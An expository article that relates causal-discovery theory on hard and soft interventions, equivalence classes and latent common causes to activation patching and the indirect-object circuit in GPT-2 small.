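# Hard and soft interventions in activation patching: which causal graphs inside a language model can be recovered

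## What are a causal graph, a transformer's components and an activation patch?

Activation patching is a technique for studying how a trained neural network computes its output. A researcher runs a language model on one text, replaces the output of one internal part with the output that part produced on a different text, and measures how much the model's prediction changes. Researchers use many such measurements to draw a circuit, a diagram of the parts that carry out a task and the connections between them.

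An arrow from one part of a circuit to another is a causal claim that changing the first part would change the second. Researchers in causal discovery study when experiments identify a single diagram of these arrows and when several diagrams fit the same results.

### Causal graphs and structural equations

A causal graph is a set of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point. A variable's direct causes are called its parents. Rules called structural equations compute each variable from its parents. The graph shows which variables enter each equation but not the equation's form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out.

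Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses a case that needs only three variables. Doctors suspect a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also causes thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy. Pearl gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Let P be 1 for a group of women who take the pill and 0 for a group who do not, let G be the share of the group who become pregnant, and let T be the number of thrombosis cases per 10,000 women:

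G = 0.20 − 0.15P

T = 2 + 3P + 40G

The graph has three arrows, P → G, G → T and P → T. P is an exogenous variable, meaning that it has no parents and its value comes from outside the system. Without the pill, G is 0.20 and T is 2 + 8 = 10. With the pill, G falls to 0.05 and T is 2 + 3 + 2 = 7.

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. If an experimenter fixed the pregnancy rate at 0.20 in both groups, the first equation would become G = 0.20 and the arrow from P to G would disappear. This is a hard intervention. A soft intervention would change the equation but keep G dependent on P, for example by replacing 0.15P with 0.10P.

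The total effect of the pill is the change in T when P changes and everything downstream responds, which is 7 − 10 = −3. The direct effect is the change in T when P changes and G stays fixed, which is (2 + 3 + 8) − 10 = +3. The pill itself raises the risk, and it lowers the number of cases only because it prevents pregnancies. Someone who measured only the total effect would get the sign of the P → T arrow wrong.

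The equations in this example are linear, so the direct effect is 3 whatever value the experimenter holds G at. If the second equation also had a term 10PG, making the pill more dangerous during pregnancy, the direct effect would be 5 with G held at 0.20 and 3.5 with G held at 0.05. Pearl points out that in nonlinear systems the direct effect depends on the values the intermediate variables are held at, and language models are very nonlinear.

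Directness also depends on the list of variables. If doctors add to the list a clotting factor that carries the pill's whole biological effect, a two-step chain through that factor replaces the arrow P → T. For a fixed list, though, the test for an arrow is definite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X is a parent of Y if there is some setting of all the other variables at which intervening on X still changes Y.

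### A transformer as a causal system

The transformer is the network design used in GPT-2 and later large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each position a vector, a long list of numbers, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP, a small feed-forward network.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a query, compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the resulting scores into weights. The head also computes a value at each of those positions, and its output is the weighted sum of these values. An MLP works on each position separately.

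None of these components overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later components take that total as their input. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the computation out in this form. At any one position:

stream after layer *l* = embedding + outputs of all heads up to layer *l* + outputs of all MLPs up to layer *l*

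After the last layer, the network rescales the total and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe how a language model corresponds to a causal model. The prompt is the exogenous variable, each component's output is a variable inside the system, and the component's calculation is that variable's structural equation. The parameters are fixed after training, so the prompt is the only source of variation, and the same prompt always gives the same activations. The full wiring, or computation graph, is therefore a causal graph that is completely known. McGrath and colleagues remark that the usual difficulties of causal analysis are almost reversed. An experimenter knows every equation down to the individual parameter, can read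 all the variables at once and can intervene on any of them as often as necessary, but the variables have no obvious meaning.

Each later component reads a single vector, the sum of all earlier contributions. Information can also travel along the residual stream without passing through a given component. The routes from input to output that go around a component form its bypass, and every head and MLP has one.

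### The indirect-object task

Most experiments relevant to recovering circuits use one small model, GPT-2 small, and one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where they gave the model prompts that stop just before a name. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

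Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 prompts built from templates, it averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

### One patch, step by step

Head 9.9, for example, is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero (some papers write L9H9). Patching it takes three runs of the model.

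1. Clean run. The researcher feeds in the Mary-and-John prompt and records the logit difference.
2. Donor run. The researcher feeds in a donor prompt with the same structure, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and saves the output of head 9.9. No name occurs twice in this prompt, so nothing in it singles out an answer.
3. Patched run. The researcher feeds in the Mary-and-John prompt again. When the computation reaches head 9.9, the saved output takes the place of the one the head has just produced, and all later components recompute from the altered stream.

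The effect of the patch is the change in logit difference from the first run to the third. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for 1,000 pairs of prompts and found that patching head 9.9 lowered the logit difference by only 0.294 on average.

Inserting corrupted activations into a clean run, as here, is called noising. Denoising does the reverse. For head 9.9, the researcher runs the model on the three-name prompt and inserts the head's output from the clean prompt. In the same experiment, this raised the logit difference by 2.575, almost nine times the size of the noising effect. The head and the prompts are the same in both cases; only the state of the rest of the network differs. The part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of other components is called its interaction effect, and it is large for this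 head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

Researchers often rescale the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that a denoising patch produces by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full recovery and 0 means no effect.

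What a patch can detect depends on the donor prompt. If a component gives the same output on both prompts, patching it has no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily. This would happen, for example, with a component that only detects that the text is in English. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which gives another valid IOI prompt with the opposite answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like this for exploring what individual components track, and a wide range of changes for checking a finished circuit.

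Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of importing a chosen one. There are three common versions:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant.
- Mean ablation substitutes the average output over a set of prompts. It erases what varies across the set and keeps what does not. Wang and colleagues averaged over three-name prompts built from the same template, so that the grammar survived and the information about who was who did not.
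- Resample ablation substitutes the output from another prompt drawn from the data. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternatives for each prompt, since single draws gave very uneven results.

In all of these experiments, the later components respond to the change, so the experiment measures a total effect. To measure a direct effect, the researcher must also clamp the components in between, holding them at their original outputs. Because the stream is additive, there is a simpler way to intervene on a single arrow. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, intervenes on the arrow from A to B by subtracting A's original output from B's input and adding A's output from the other prompt. Every other component still receives A's original output.

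### The 26-head circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads with a direct effect on the output, then for heads with a direct effect on those, and so on. Their method, path patching, patches one head and clamps all the others, so the change can reach its target only through the residual stream and the MLPs. They identified 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the Mary-and-John prompt |
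|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and supply the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up the signal and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
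| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally; as a group, make up for the Name Movers when those are ablated |

In the causal graph over groups of heads, the main path runs from the Previous Token heads to the Induction heads, then to the S-Inhibition heads, the Name Movers and the logits. The Duplicate Token heads also have an edge to the S-Inhibition heads.

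The evidence for these roles is uneven. The Name Movers are well documented. On average they place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, and in a separate test of what they write, the name they were given was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time. When Wang and colleagues patched all four S-Inhibition heads from prompts in which the two names had swapped roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The team left out some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction heads for lack of time.

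The Backup Name Movers were unexpected. Ablating all three Name Movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, and a second round of path patching then showed other heads performing the Name Movers' role. Four of the eight backup heads closely resemble Name Movers, while the other four vary in their behavior.

The graph also leaves out the MLPs. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on them while tracing the circuit, though they found that the model fails the task when every MLP after the first layer is knocked out. An arrow between two heads may therefore represent an effect that passes through MLPs, and it counts as direct only because the graph's variables are all heads.

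### Two meanings of faithfulness

The word "faithfulness" has unrelated meanings in the two literatures. In work on language models, circuit faithfulness is how much of the model's task behaviour remains when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. The 26 heads keep 87% of the logit difference, a gap of 0.46 from the full model. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the Backup and Negative Name Movers, which had a gap of only 0.1. The smaller circuit scores better even though it omits heads that affect the output, so a high score alone doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

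In causal discovery, the faithfulness assumption is that every independence in the data comes from the graph, and not from cancellation or determinism. The assumption fails in the pill example if 6P replaces 3P in the original equation for T. Women on the pill then have 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 cases, exactly as many as women off it, so the pill and thrombosis look unrelated although two causal routes connect them. Ablating the Name Movers is somewhat similar, since a large loss and a large compensation nearly cancel.

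### Which arrows can experiments establish?

GPT-2 small is far behind current models, but its IOI circuit remains the main test case. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviour in a network, and the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the IOI task to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, partly because there is so much earlier work for comparison. Because the circuit is well known, an AI agent that appears to rediscover it may be partly remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups but credits the discovery to Anthropic, although most of the team worked at Redwood Research.

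*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the main task of the field as getting from the computation graph to a smaller causal graph that explains one behaviour. In GPT-2 small, any head can influence any head in a later layer, which allows 9,504 arrows between heads even without distinguishing token positions. A published circuit keeps a small fraction of them. Patching head 9.9 shows that its output affects the answer, by 0.294 or 2.575 depending on the direction, but does not show which earlier heads supplied the information or which later heads used it. The open question is which arrows between components such experiments can establish, and which would remain in doubt however many patches one ran.

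## What do hard and soft interventions reveal when every variable is measured?

Researchers have worked out exactly which arrows an experimenter can establish in an idealised case, where the variables have no unmeasured common causes and the data are unlimited. The answer depends on how many variables an experiment targets at once and on whether the interventions are hard or soft.

### A switch added to the graph

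Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, represent an intervention on a variable X by a switch, I, that is either off or on. Nothing in the system causes I, and I directly causes X and nothing else. While the switch is off, every variable follows its usual distribution. Turning it on changes one factor of the joint distribution and leaves the rest alone:

- In a hard intervention, P(X | parents of X) becomes P(X | I = on).
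- In a soft intervention, P(X | parents of X) becomes P(X | parents of X, I = on).

Only the hard intervention removes the arrows into X.

Eberhardt and Scheines use income as an example. A hard intervention would assign incomes at random, at enormous cost, and would leave some people with too little to live on. A soft intervention would add $10,000 a year to each person's income, which would still depend on education, parental income and social status. Hard interventions may be impossible for some variables. Eberhardt and Scheines cite the philosopher John Campbell, who argues that nobody can make a person's belief independent of that person's earlier beliefs and experiences.

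The names vary from author to author. Eberhardt and Scheines call hard interventions "structural" and soft ones "parametric". Other writers use "perfect", "ideal", "surgical" or "independent" for the hard kind, and "imperfect", "dependent", "conditional" or "mechanism change" for the soft kind.

Some interventions fit neither definition. Mascaro and Castelletti (2023), in *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions*, describe a city that wants cleaner air in one district. Banning cars sets traffic to zero, which is a hard intervention on traffic. Requiring particulate filters weakens the effect of traffic on air quality, which is a soft intervention on air quality. The city could also decide how many cars to admit based on the air quality at the start of the week. This policy gives traffic a new parent, which adds an arrow to the graph. Mascaro and Castelletti call any intervention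 that may change the set of parents "general", though some authors would still call this policy a soft intervention.

### What observation alone can settle

Two assumptions connect a graph to data. The Markov condition states that the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

P(X₁, …, X_N) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(X_N | parents of X_N)

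It follows that, given its parents, a variable is independent of everything that is not one of its effects. In the chain X → Y → Z, someone who knows Y learns nothing more about Z from X. The faithfulness assumption is that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Under both assumptions, a researcher can infer from the independences in the data which graphs could have produced them.

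Several causal graphs could usually have produced the same observational data. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2019) gives the standard example of X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z. All three imply only that X and Z are independent once Y is known, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them.

The graph X → Y ← Z is different because Y is a collider, a variable that two others point into when no arrow joins those two. Colliders can be recognised in passive data because the two variables pointing into a collider are independent until the researcher takes the collider into account. For example, suppose X and Z are coin tosses, scored 0 or 1, and Y is their sum. The tosses are independent, but someone who knows that the sum is 1 can work out either toss from the other.

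Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same skeleton (the set of pairs joined by an arrow, whichever way it points) and the same colliders. Such graphs form an observational equivalence class. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, sort the 25 possible graphs on three variables into 11 such classes. Only four graphs, the empty one and the three colliders, are alone in their class. The largest class contains the six graphs in which every pair is joined, and passive data cannot reveal the direction of any arrow in them.

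### What happens to the arrows into the target

Eberhardt and Scheines use a graph from that largest class, with the arrows A → B, A → C and B → C. If an experimenter who does not know the graph randomises C, both arrows into C disappear, so C becomes independent of A and B, while A and B remain associated. The experimenter learns that C causes neither of them and that an arrow joins A and B, but gets no evidence of whether A or B normally influences C. Eight graphs fit the result, because the arrow between A and B can point either way and A → C and B → C can each be present or absent.

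A second experiment, randomising A, resolves this. A has no parents, so randomising it removes none of the three arrows. A covaries with B, and C does not cause B, so the graph must contain A → B. B and C stay associated after controlling for A, so an arrow joins them, and it must be B → C because the first experiment ruled out C → B. A and C also stay associated after controlling for B, so by the same reasoning the graph contains A → C.

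A soft intervention on C leaves both arrows in place and adds a third, from the switch. The experimenter flips the switch at random, so it is independent of A. But among cases with the same value of C, the switch and A are dependent, like the two coin tosses once their sum is known. C is therefore a collider between the switch and A, so the arrow between A and C must point into C. The same test orients B → C.

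The income example shows why this works. If an economist hands out the $10,000 at random, recipients are on average as well educated as non-recipients. Among people who end up with $50,000, however, the recipients would have had $40,000 without the payment, so they tend to be less educated than the others. The payment and education are unrelated overall but related at a fixed income, which shows that education influences income. An effect of income, such as health, gives a different pattern, because it differs between recipients and non-recipients overall.

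A soft intervention on C does not orient the arrow between A and B. But the experimenter can also intervene softly on B in the same experiment, using a separate switch. B is then a collider between that switch and A, so one experiment is enough to recover the whole graph.

### How many experiments are enough?

For each kind of intervention, theorists have worked out how many experiments are enough to recover any graph on N variables, and have shown that some graphs require that many. These numbers apply when the experimenter starts with no knowledge of the graph and learns every independence in each experiment without error.

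With one hard intervention per experiment, N variables require N − 1 experiments. In the proof by Eberhardt and colleagues, the experimenter randomises all the variables but one, one at a time and in any order. When there are more than three variables, every pair has at least one experiment in which neither member is randomised, and that experiment shows whether an arrow joins the two. If one does, an experiment that randomises one member of the pair gives the arrow's direction. If the other member covaries with the randomised variable, the arrow points towards that other member, since an arrow the other way would complete a cycle. Otherwise, the arrow points towards the randomised variable.

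Fewer than N − 1 experiments may not be enough to recover the graph. After N − 2 experiments, two variables have not been intervened on, and if both cause all the others, we can't tell from the data which way the arrow between them points. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't improve this worst case.

An experimenter could test each possible arrow by varying the suspected cause while holding every other variable fixed, and repeating this for every combination of the other variables' values. For ten genes with three expression levels each, Eberhardt and colleagues calculate that this would take up to 295,245 experiments, whereas randomising one gene at a time takes nine. They conclude that fixing other variables is never an advantage, though this conclusion depends on the faithfulness assumption.

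Soft interventions on one variable at a time also require N − 1 experiments. Each switch forms a collider with every cause of its target, so each experiment reveals the arrows into its target. The last variable needs no switch because the other experiments reveal which of its neighbours are its effects, and the rest must be its causes.

Hard and soft interventions differ when one experiment can target many variables. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) prove in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that log₂(N) + 1 hard experiments are enough to recover the causal graph over N variables. Randomising only one variable of a pair tests for an arrow from that variable to the other. If neither is randomised, the experiment tests whether an arrow joins them. Randomising both reveals nothing about the pair, because it cuts any arrow between them. Each pair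 therefore needs one experiment that randomises only one of the variables, and another that randomises either only the other variable or neither.

The experimenter can choose the targets by giving each variable a different binary number and, in experiment *j*, randomising every variable whose *j*-th digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so every pair gets a test of direction. Every pair also gets its second test unless one of the two numbers is all 1s, because that variable is randomised in every experiment. With eight variables and three digits, one variable has to be 111, so the experimenter needs a fourth experiment without interventions. The exact bound on the number of experiments is log₂(N) rounded down, plus one.

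GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If each head is a variable, eight hard experiments would be enough, because seven binary digits give only 127 usable numbers and eight give 255. An experiment that randomises 72 of the variables tests one direction of influence for 5,184 of the 10,296 pairs. If each experiment could randomise at most eight variables, the bound from Eberhardt and colleagues would be 44 experiments.

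Eberhardt and Scheines prove that a single experiment is enough to recover the causal graph over N variables if it applies soft interventions to N − 1 of them at once. Soft interventions can be combined this way because they do not cut arrows, so one does not hide the evidence that another provides.

| Experiments for N = 144 | One target per experiment | Any number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 143 | 8 |
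| Soft | 143 | 1 |

The theorems would give these figures for a system of this size only if their assumptions held. Those assumptions include faithfulness, no cycles, no unmeasured common causes, and the ability to intervene on every variable independently of the others.

Background knowledge can considerably lower the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt (2012), in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery*, considers an experimenter who already knows the observational equivalence class. In an example with five variables, the class contains 12 of the 29,281 possible graphs, and two experiments always suffice. Eberhardt conjectured that the number depends only on the size of the largest clique, the largest set of variables in which an arrow joins every pair. Hauser and Bühlmann (2012) proved this in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional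 Data*. If the largest clique whose arrows have unknown directions has *c* members, the experimenter needs log₂(*c*) hard experiments, rounded up. A long chain with no known directions therefore needs only one experiment, since its largest clique has two members.

*Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) distinguishes searching for an unknown graph within an observational class from verifying whether one proposed member of the class is the true graph.

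Limited data can cancel the benefit of choosing intervention targets optimally. Hauser and Bühlmann compared optimal targets with random ones in simulations of randomly generated systems. In systems of 30 variables, optimal targets were no better with 50 samples per intervention, because errors in estimating the graph outweighed the difference, but their advantage became noticeable with 5,000 samples.

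### When the two kinds give the same answer

Too few experiments leave a set of candidate graphs, called the interventional equivalence class. According to *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025), Tian and Pearl were the first to study when two graphs remain indistinguishable after interventions. In 2001 they gave a criterion for soft interventions on single variables.

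*Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) describes the equivalence classes for hard interventions on any number of variables. Two graphs are equivalent if they have the same skeleton and colliders and if, for each experiment, their skeletons still match after the arrows into the targets are removed. The result requires that each variable be left without intervention in at least one experiment. Hauser and Bühlmann suspected that it also held for soft interventions.

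Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018) proved in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* that hard and soft interventions on the same variables narrow the possible graphs to the same equivalence class, provided the researcher also has observational data, recorded without any intervention. They add one node to the graph for each intervention, with an arrow to every variable the intervention targets. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when these enlarged graphs have the same skeleton and the same colliders.

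Their example is the chain 1 → 2 → 3, with one intervention on variable 2 and another on variable 3. The graph predicts what should stay constant across the datasets. The distribution of 1 is the same in all of them, the intervention on 2 does not alter how 3 depends on 2, and the intervention on 3 does not alter how 2 depends on 1. Passive data could not separate this chain from two other graphs, but the intervention on 2 separates all three:

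| Graph | Collider at 2 in the enlarged graph | Variables whose distribution changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 3 | intervention → 2 ← 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 1 ← 2 → 3 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 1 ← 2 ← 3 | intervention → 2 ← 3 | 1 and 2 |

Hard and soft interventions give the same pattern in the last column. The choice of target matters more than the type of intervention. Intervening on 3 alone would leave 1 → 2 → 3 and 1 ← 2 → 3 indistinguishable, because both enlarged graphs have the same collider at 3.

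Hard interventions can match soft ones here because the observational data still contain the evidence that a hard intervention destroys. Those data show that an arrow joins variables 1 and 2, so the experiment only has to determine its direction.

Without observational data, the equivalence does not hold. Yang and colleagues give an example with two variables and two experiments, one targeting variable 1 and the other targeting variable 2. If the interventions are hard, the experimenter can tell 1 → 2 from 1 ← 2, because the two variables covary only when the cause is randomised. If the interventions are soft and the true graph is 1 → 2, the first experiment changes the distribution of 1 and the second changes how 2 depends on 1, so both may differ between the two datasets. Any such pair of datasets could also have come from 1 ← 2, with the first experiment changing how 1 depends on 2 and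 the second changing the distribution of 2. A third dataset without interventions would distinguish the two graphs, because under 1 → 2 the way 2 depends on 1 must be the same in that dataset as in the first experiment.

One soft experiment can replace eight hard ones, which is consistent with hard and soft interventions yielding the same equivalence class because the two results count experiments differently. Eberhardt and Scheines give every variable its own switch and flip the switches independently, so a single soft experiment contains many combinations of targets. Yang and colleagues would treat each combination as a separate intervention. If all the switches were flipped together, the enlarged graph would have a single added node pointing at every target, and the experiment would not orient arrows between targets, whether it was hard or soft.

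Hard and soft interventions still differ in practice, because a hard intervention that is always on hides the arrows into its target. Eberhardt and Scheines point out that soft interventions work even if all of them are always on, as long as their strength varies, as it would if everyone received a payment of random size.

Treating soft interventions as hard ones makes the recovered graph less accurate. Yang and colleagues compared two versions of a search algorithm, one that assumes hard interventions and one that allows both kinds, on randomly generated graphs of 10 and 20 variables. The two versions performed about equally well when the interventions were hard. When the interventions weakened the incoming arrows tenfold, or worked only half the time, the version that allows both kinds recovered the graphs more accurately.

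Current methods can still identify a causal graph only up to its equivalence class. *PACER* (Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that handles thousands of variables, and it advises users to treat the output as one plausible member of an interventional class. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes that the theorems about these classes, by Hauser and Bühlmann and by Yang and colleagues, compare distributions over many contexts. Two models can match on those distributions and still predict different effects for an intervention in a particular case.

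### The costs of soft interventions

The table of counts makes soft interventions look better than they are, because one soft experiment may need far more data than any one of the eight hard experiments it replaces. Eberhardt and Scheines warn that recovering a graph from soft interventions takes more independence tests, and that each test has to take more variables into account. Every added variable splits the data further, so ten yes-or-no variables divide 10,000 observations into 1,024 groups that average fewer than ten observations.

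*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) shows that hard interventions can also work under a weaker form of the faithfulness assumption. This form requires only that an intervention visibly change its most immediate effects, the variables it reaches by a single route, where nothing can cancel the change. When the pill's two effects on thrombosis cancel in the birth-control example, the pill still visibly lowers the pregnancy rate. An experimenter who then also sets that rate will see the pill's direct effect on thrombosis. So holding other variables fixed is useful after all when causal routes may cancel.

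Randomising a variable also removes the influence of any unmeasured common causes on it, whereas a soft intervention leaves that influence in place.

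## What changes when some common causes are not measured?

The experiment counts in the previous section assume that the researcher has measured every variable that influences two or more of the others. An unmeasured variable of this kind is called a latent common cause. Graphs usually show it as a double-headed arrow, so Z ↔ Y means that something unmeasured influences both Z and Y. When there may be latent common causes, hard and soft interventions on the same variables can narrow the candidate graphs to different sets, even if the researcher also has observational data.

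### A connection that controlling for variables cannot block

*Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu, 2025) compares two graphs. The first is the chain X → Z → Y with a latent common cause of Z and Y. The second adds the arrow X → Y. To illustrate, suppose X is education, Z is income and Y is health, and unrecorded childhood illness lowers both income and health. Education then affects health only through income in the first graph, but also by another route in the second.

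Without a latent common cause, an economist could test whether education affects health only through income by comparing people with the same income. If it does, education and health would be unrelated within each income group. Childhood illness spoils this comparison because education and illness both affect income, which makes income a collider. Among people who earn $50,000, the more educated are more likely to have been ill as children, so they tend to be less healthy. If the economist ignores income instead, education and health are associated because education affects health through income. So in both graphs, education and health are associated whether or not the economist controls for income.

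The route X → Z ↔ Y is an inducing path, which means that every variable between its ends is a collider on the path and a direct or indirect cause of one of the ends. Controlling for Z opens the path because Z is a collider, and not controlling for Z leaves open the causal chain from X through Z to Y. The ends of an inducing path therefore look directly connected in the data even when no arrow joins them.

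A hard intervention on income removes both arrows into it. If the economist assigns incomes at random, education and health become unrelated in the first graph but stay related in the second. A random payment of $10,000 is a soft intervention and can't distinguish the graphs, because income still depends on education and childhood illness and the inducing path remains. Comparing the health of recipients and non-recipients doesn't help, because the payment changes health in both graphs. Zhou and colleagues show that the two graphs are in the same equivalence class under a soft intervention on Z (income in this example) and in different classes under a hard one.

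### How much more do hard interventions reveal?

Zhou and colleagues measured the difference by listing every graph on two, three and four measured variables, allowing any pair to share an unmeasured common cause. They picked one at random as the true graph and chose two datasets, each either observational or with an intervention on a single variable. Then they counted the graphs that these datasets could not distinguish from the true one, first for hard interventions and then for soft ones. They repeated this for 30 true graphs of each size.

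| Measured variables | Possible graphs | Average class size, hard | Average class size, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 200 | 19.5 | 30.6 |
| 4 | 34,752 | 677 | 1,219 |

The averages for four variables have standard errors of 228 and 362, because class size varies greatly between true graphs. Hard classes were on average 0.56 times the size of soft ones, with an error of 0.18. A second simulation gives firmer evidence. In graphs with an arrow between every pair of variables and a latent common cause for about half the pairs, this ratio fell from 0.72 with two variables to 0.42 with six.

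The gap between hard and soft interventions also grows as latent common causes become more frequent. There are almost 30 million possible graphs on five variables, so the team compared each of 50 true graphs with 23,025 random ones. When about one pair of variables in ten had a latent common cause, 2.0% of the random graphs were indistinguishable from the true one under hard interventions and 2.4% under soft ones, a difference within the margin of error. When about nine pairs in ten had a latent common cause, the figures were 3.4% for hard interventions and 9.3% for soft ones.

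### What soft interventions can still identify

Soft interventions still work in some graphs with latent common causes. Eberhardt and Scheines consider X → Y with a latent common cause of the two and a separate random switch on each. In the income example, a random payment has no causes in common with health, so if recipients become healthier, income must affect health, whatever else influences both. If health affected income instead, a randomly assigned medical treatment would change incomes, while the payment would not change health. The second switch is necessary in general, because with the payment alone the economist could not distinguish an arrow from health to income from no arrow.

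Eberhardt and Scheines also give two graphs that soft interventions on every variable cannot distinguish. Both contain the chain A → C → B and a latent common cause for each pair of variables, but only one contains the arrow A → B. Changing A changes B in both graphs, because the effect travels through C, and controlling for C opens routes through the latent causes. They checked all possible sets of control variables with a computer program. If the missing arrow were C → B instead, the switch on C would have no association with B, and soft interventions would reveal the difference.

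They conclude that neither kind of intervention is stronger in general. The averages from Zhou and colleagues are compatible with this, since a hard intervention can be more informative in most small graphs but destroy useful evidence in others.

Kocaoglu, Jaber and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Variables from Soft Interventions*, worked out a general theory of the soft case. Besides the usual independence tests, they compare datasets in two ways:

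- If a soft intervention on X changes the distribution of Y, then X is a cause of Y.
- If it changes the distribution of Y among cases with the same value of X, then X and Y have a latent common cause, or a longer inducing path with the same effect connects them.

For the second comparison, suppose half the population were ill as children and earn $40,000, while the other half were healthy as children and earn $50,000. After everyone receives $10,000, the people with $50,000 are those who were ill, not those who were healthy. Average health at that income gets worse even though the payment harmed nobody. If income and health had no common cause, average health at a given income would stay the same.

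Kocaoglu and colleagues prove a criterion for when two graphs are equivalent under these tests. It is similar to Yang and colleagues' theorem for fully measured systems, but adds a condition for certain longer paths. The graphs it compares have a line between any two variables that no set of measured variables can separate, so an inducing path appears as a line. Both education graphs have an arrow from education to health here. An arrow in an algorithm's output therefore means that one variable causes the other, though the effect may pass entirely through other measured variables.

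The theory assumes that whenever two experiments intervene on the same variable, they change it in the same way. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets* (Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. It also covers cases where the experimenter does not know which variables an intervention changed, as often happens when a biologist adds a chemical to a cell.

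Jaber and colleagues compare X → Y, with a latent common cause of the two, to Y → X. If the experimenter knows that the intervention changed only the rule for X, a change in Y eliminates Y → X. If the intervention may also have changed the rule for Y, both graphs fit. Not knowing the targets can enlarge the equivalence class but cannot shrink it. Jaber and colleagues prove that their algorithm still finds every arrowhead and tail shared by all the graphs in the class. A researcher who patches a chosen attention head knows the target, so this extra ambiguity does not arise.

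### When one intervention at a time is not enough

Hard interventions can also fail if the experimenter makes only one at a time. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, uses nearly the same pair of graphs as the three-variable example above: A → C → B with and without the arrow A → B. Here a latent variable U influences A and B, and another, V, influences C and B. None of the three possible experiments on a single variable settles whether A → B exists:

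- Randomising A leaves A and B associated in both graphs, because A affects B through C. Controlling for C does not help, because C is a collider between A and V.
- Randomising C leaves A and B associated in both graphs, because U influences both.
- Randomising B removes the arrow in question.

Randomising A and C together does settle it. Only the arrow A → B can then make A and B dependent.

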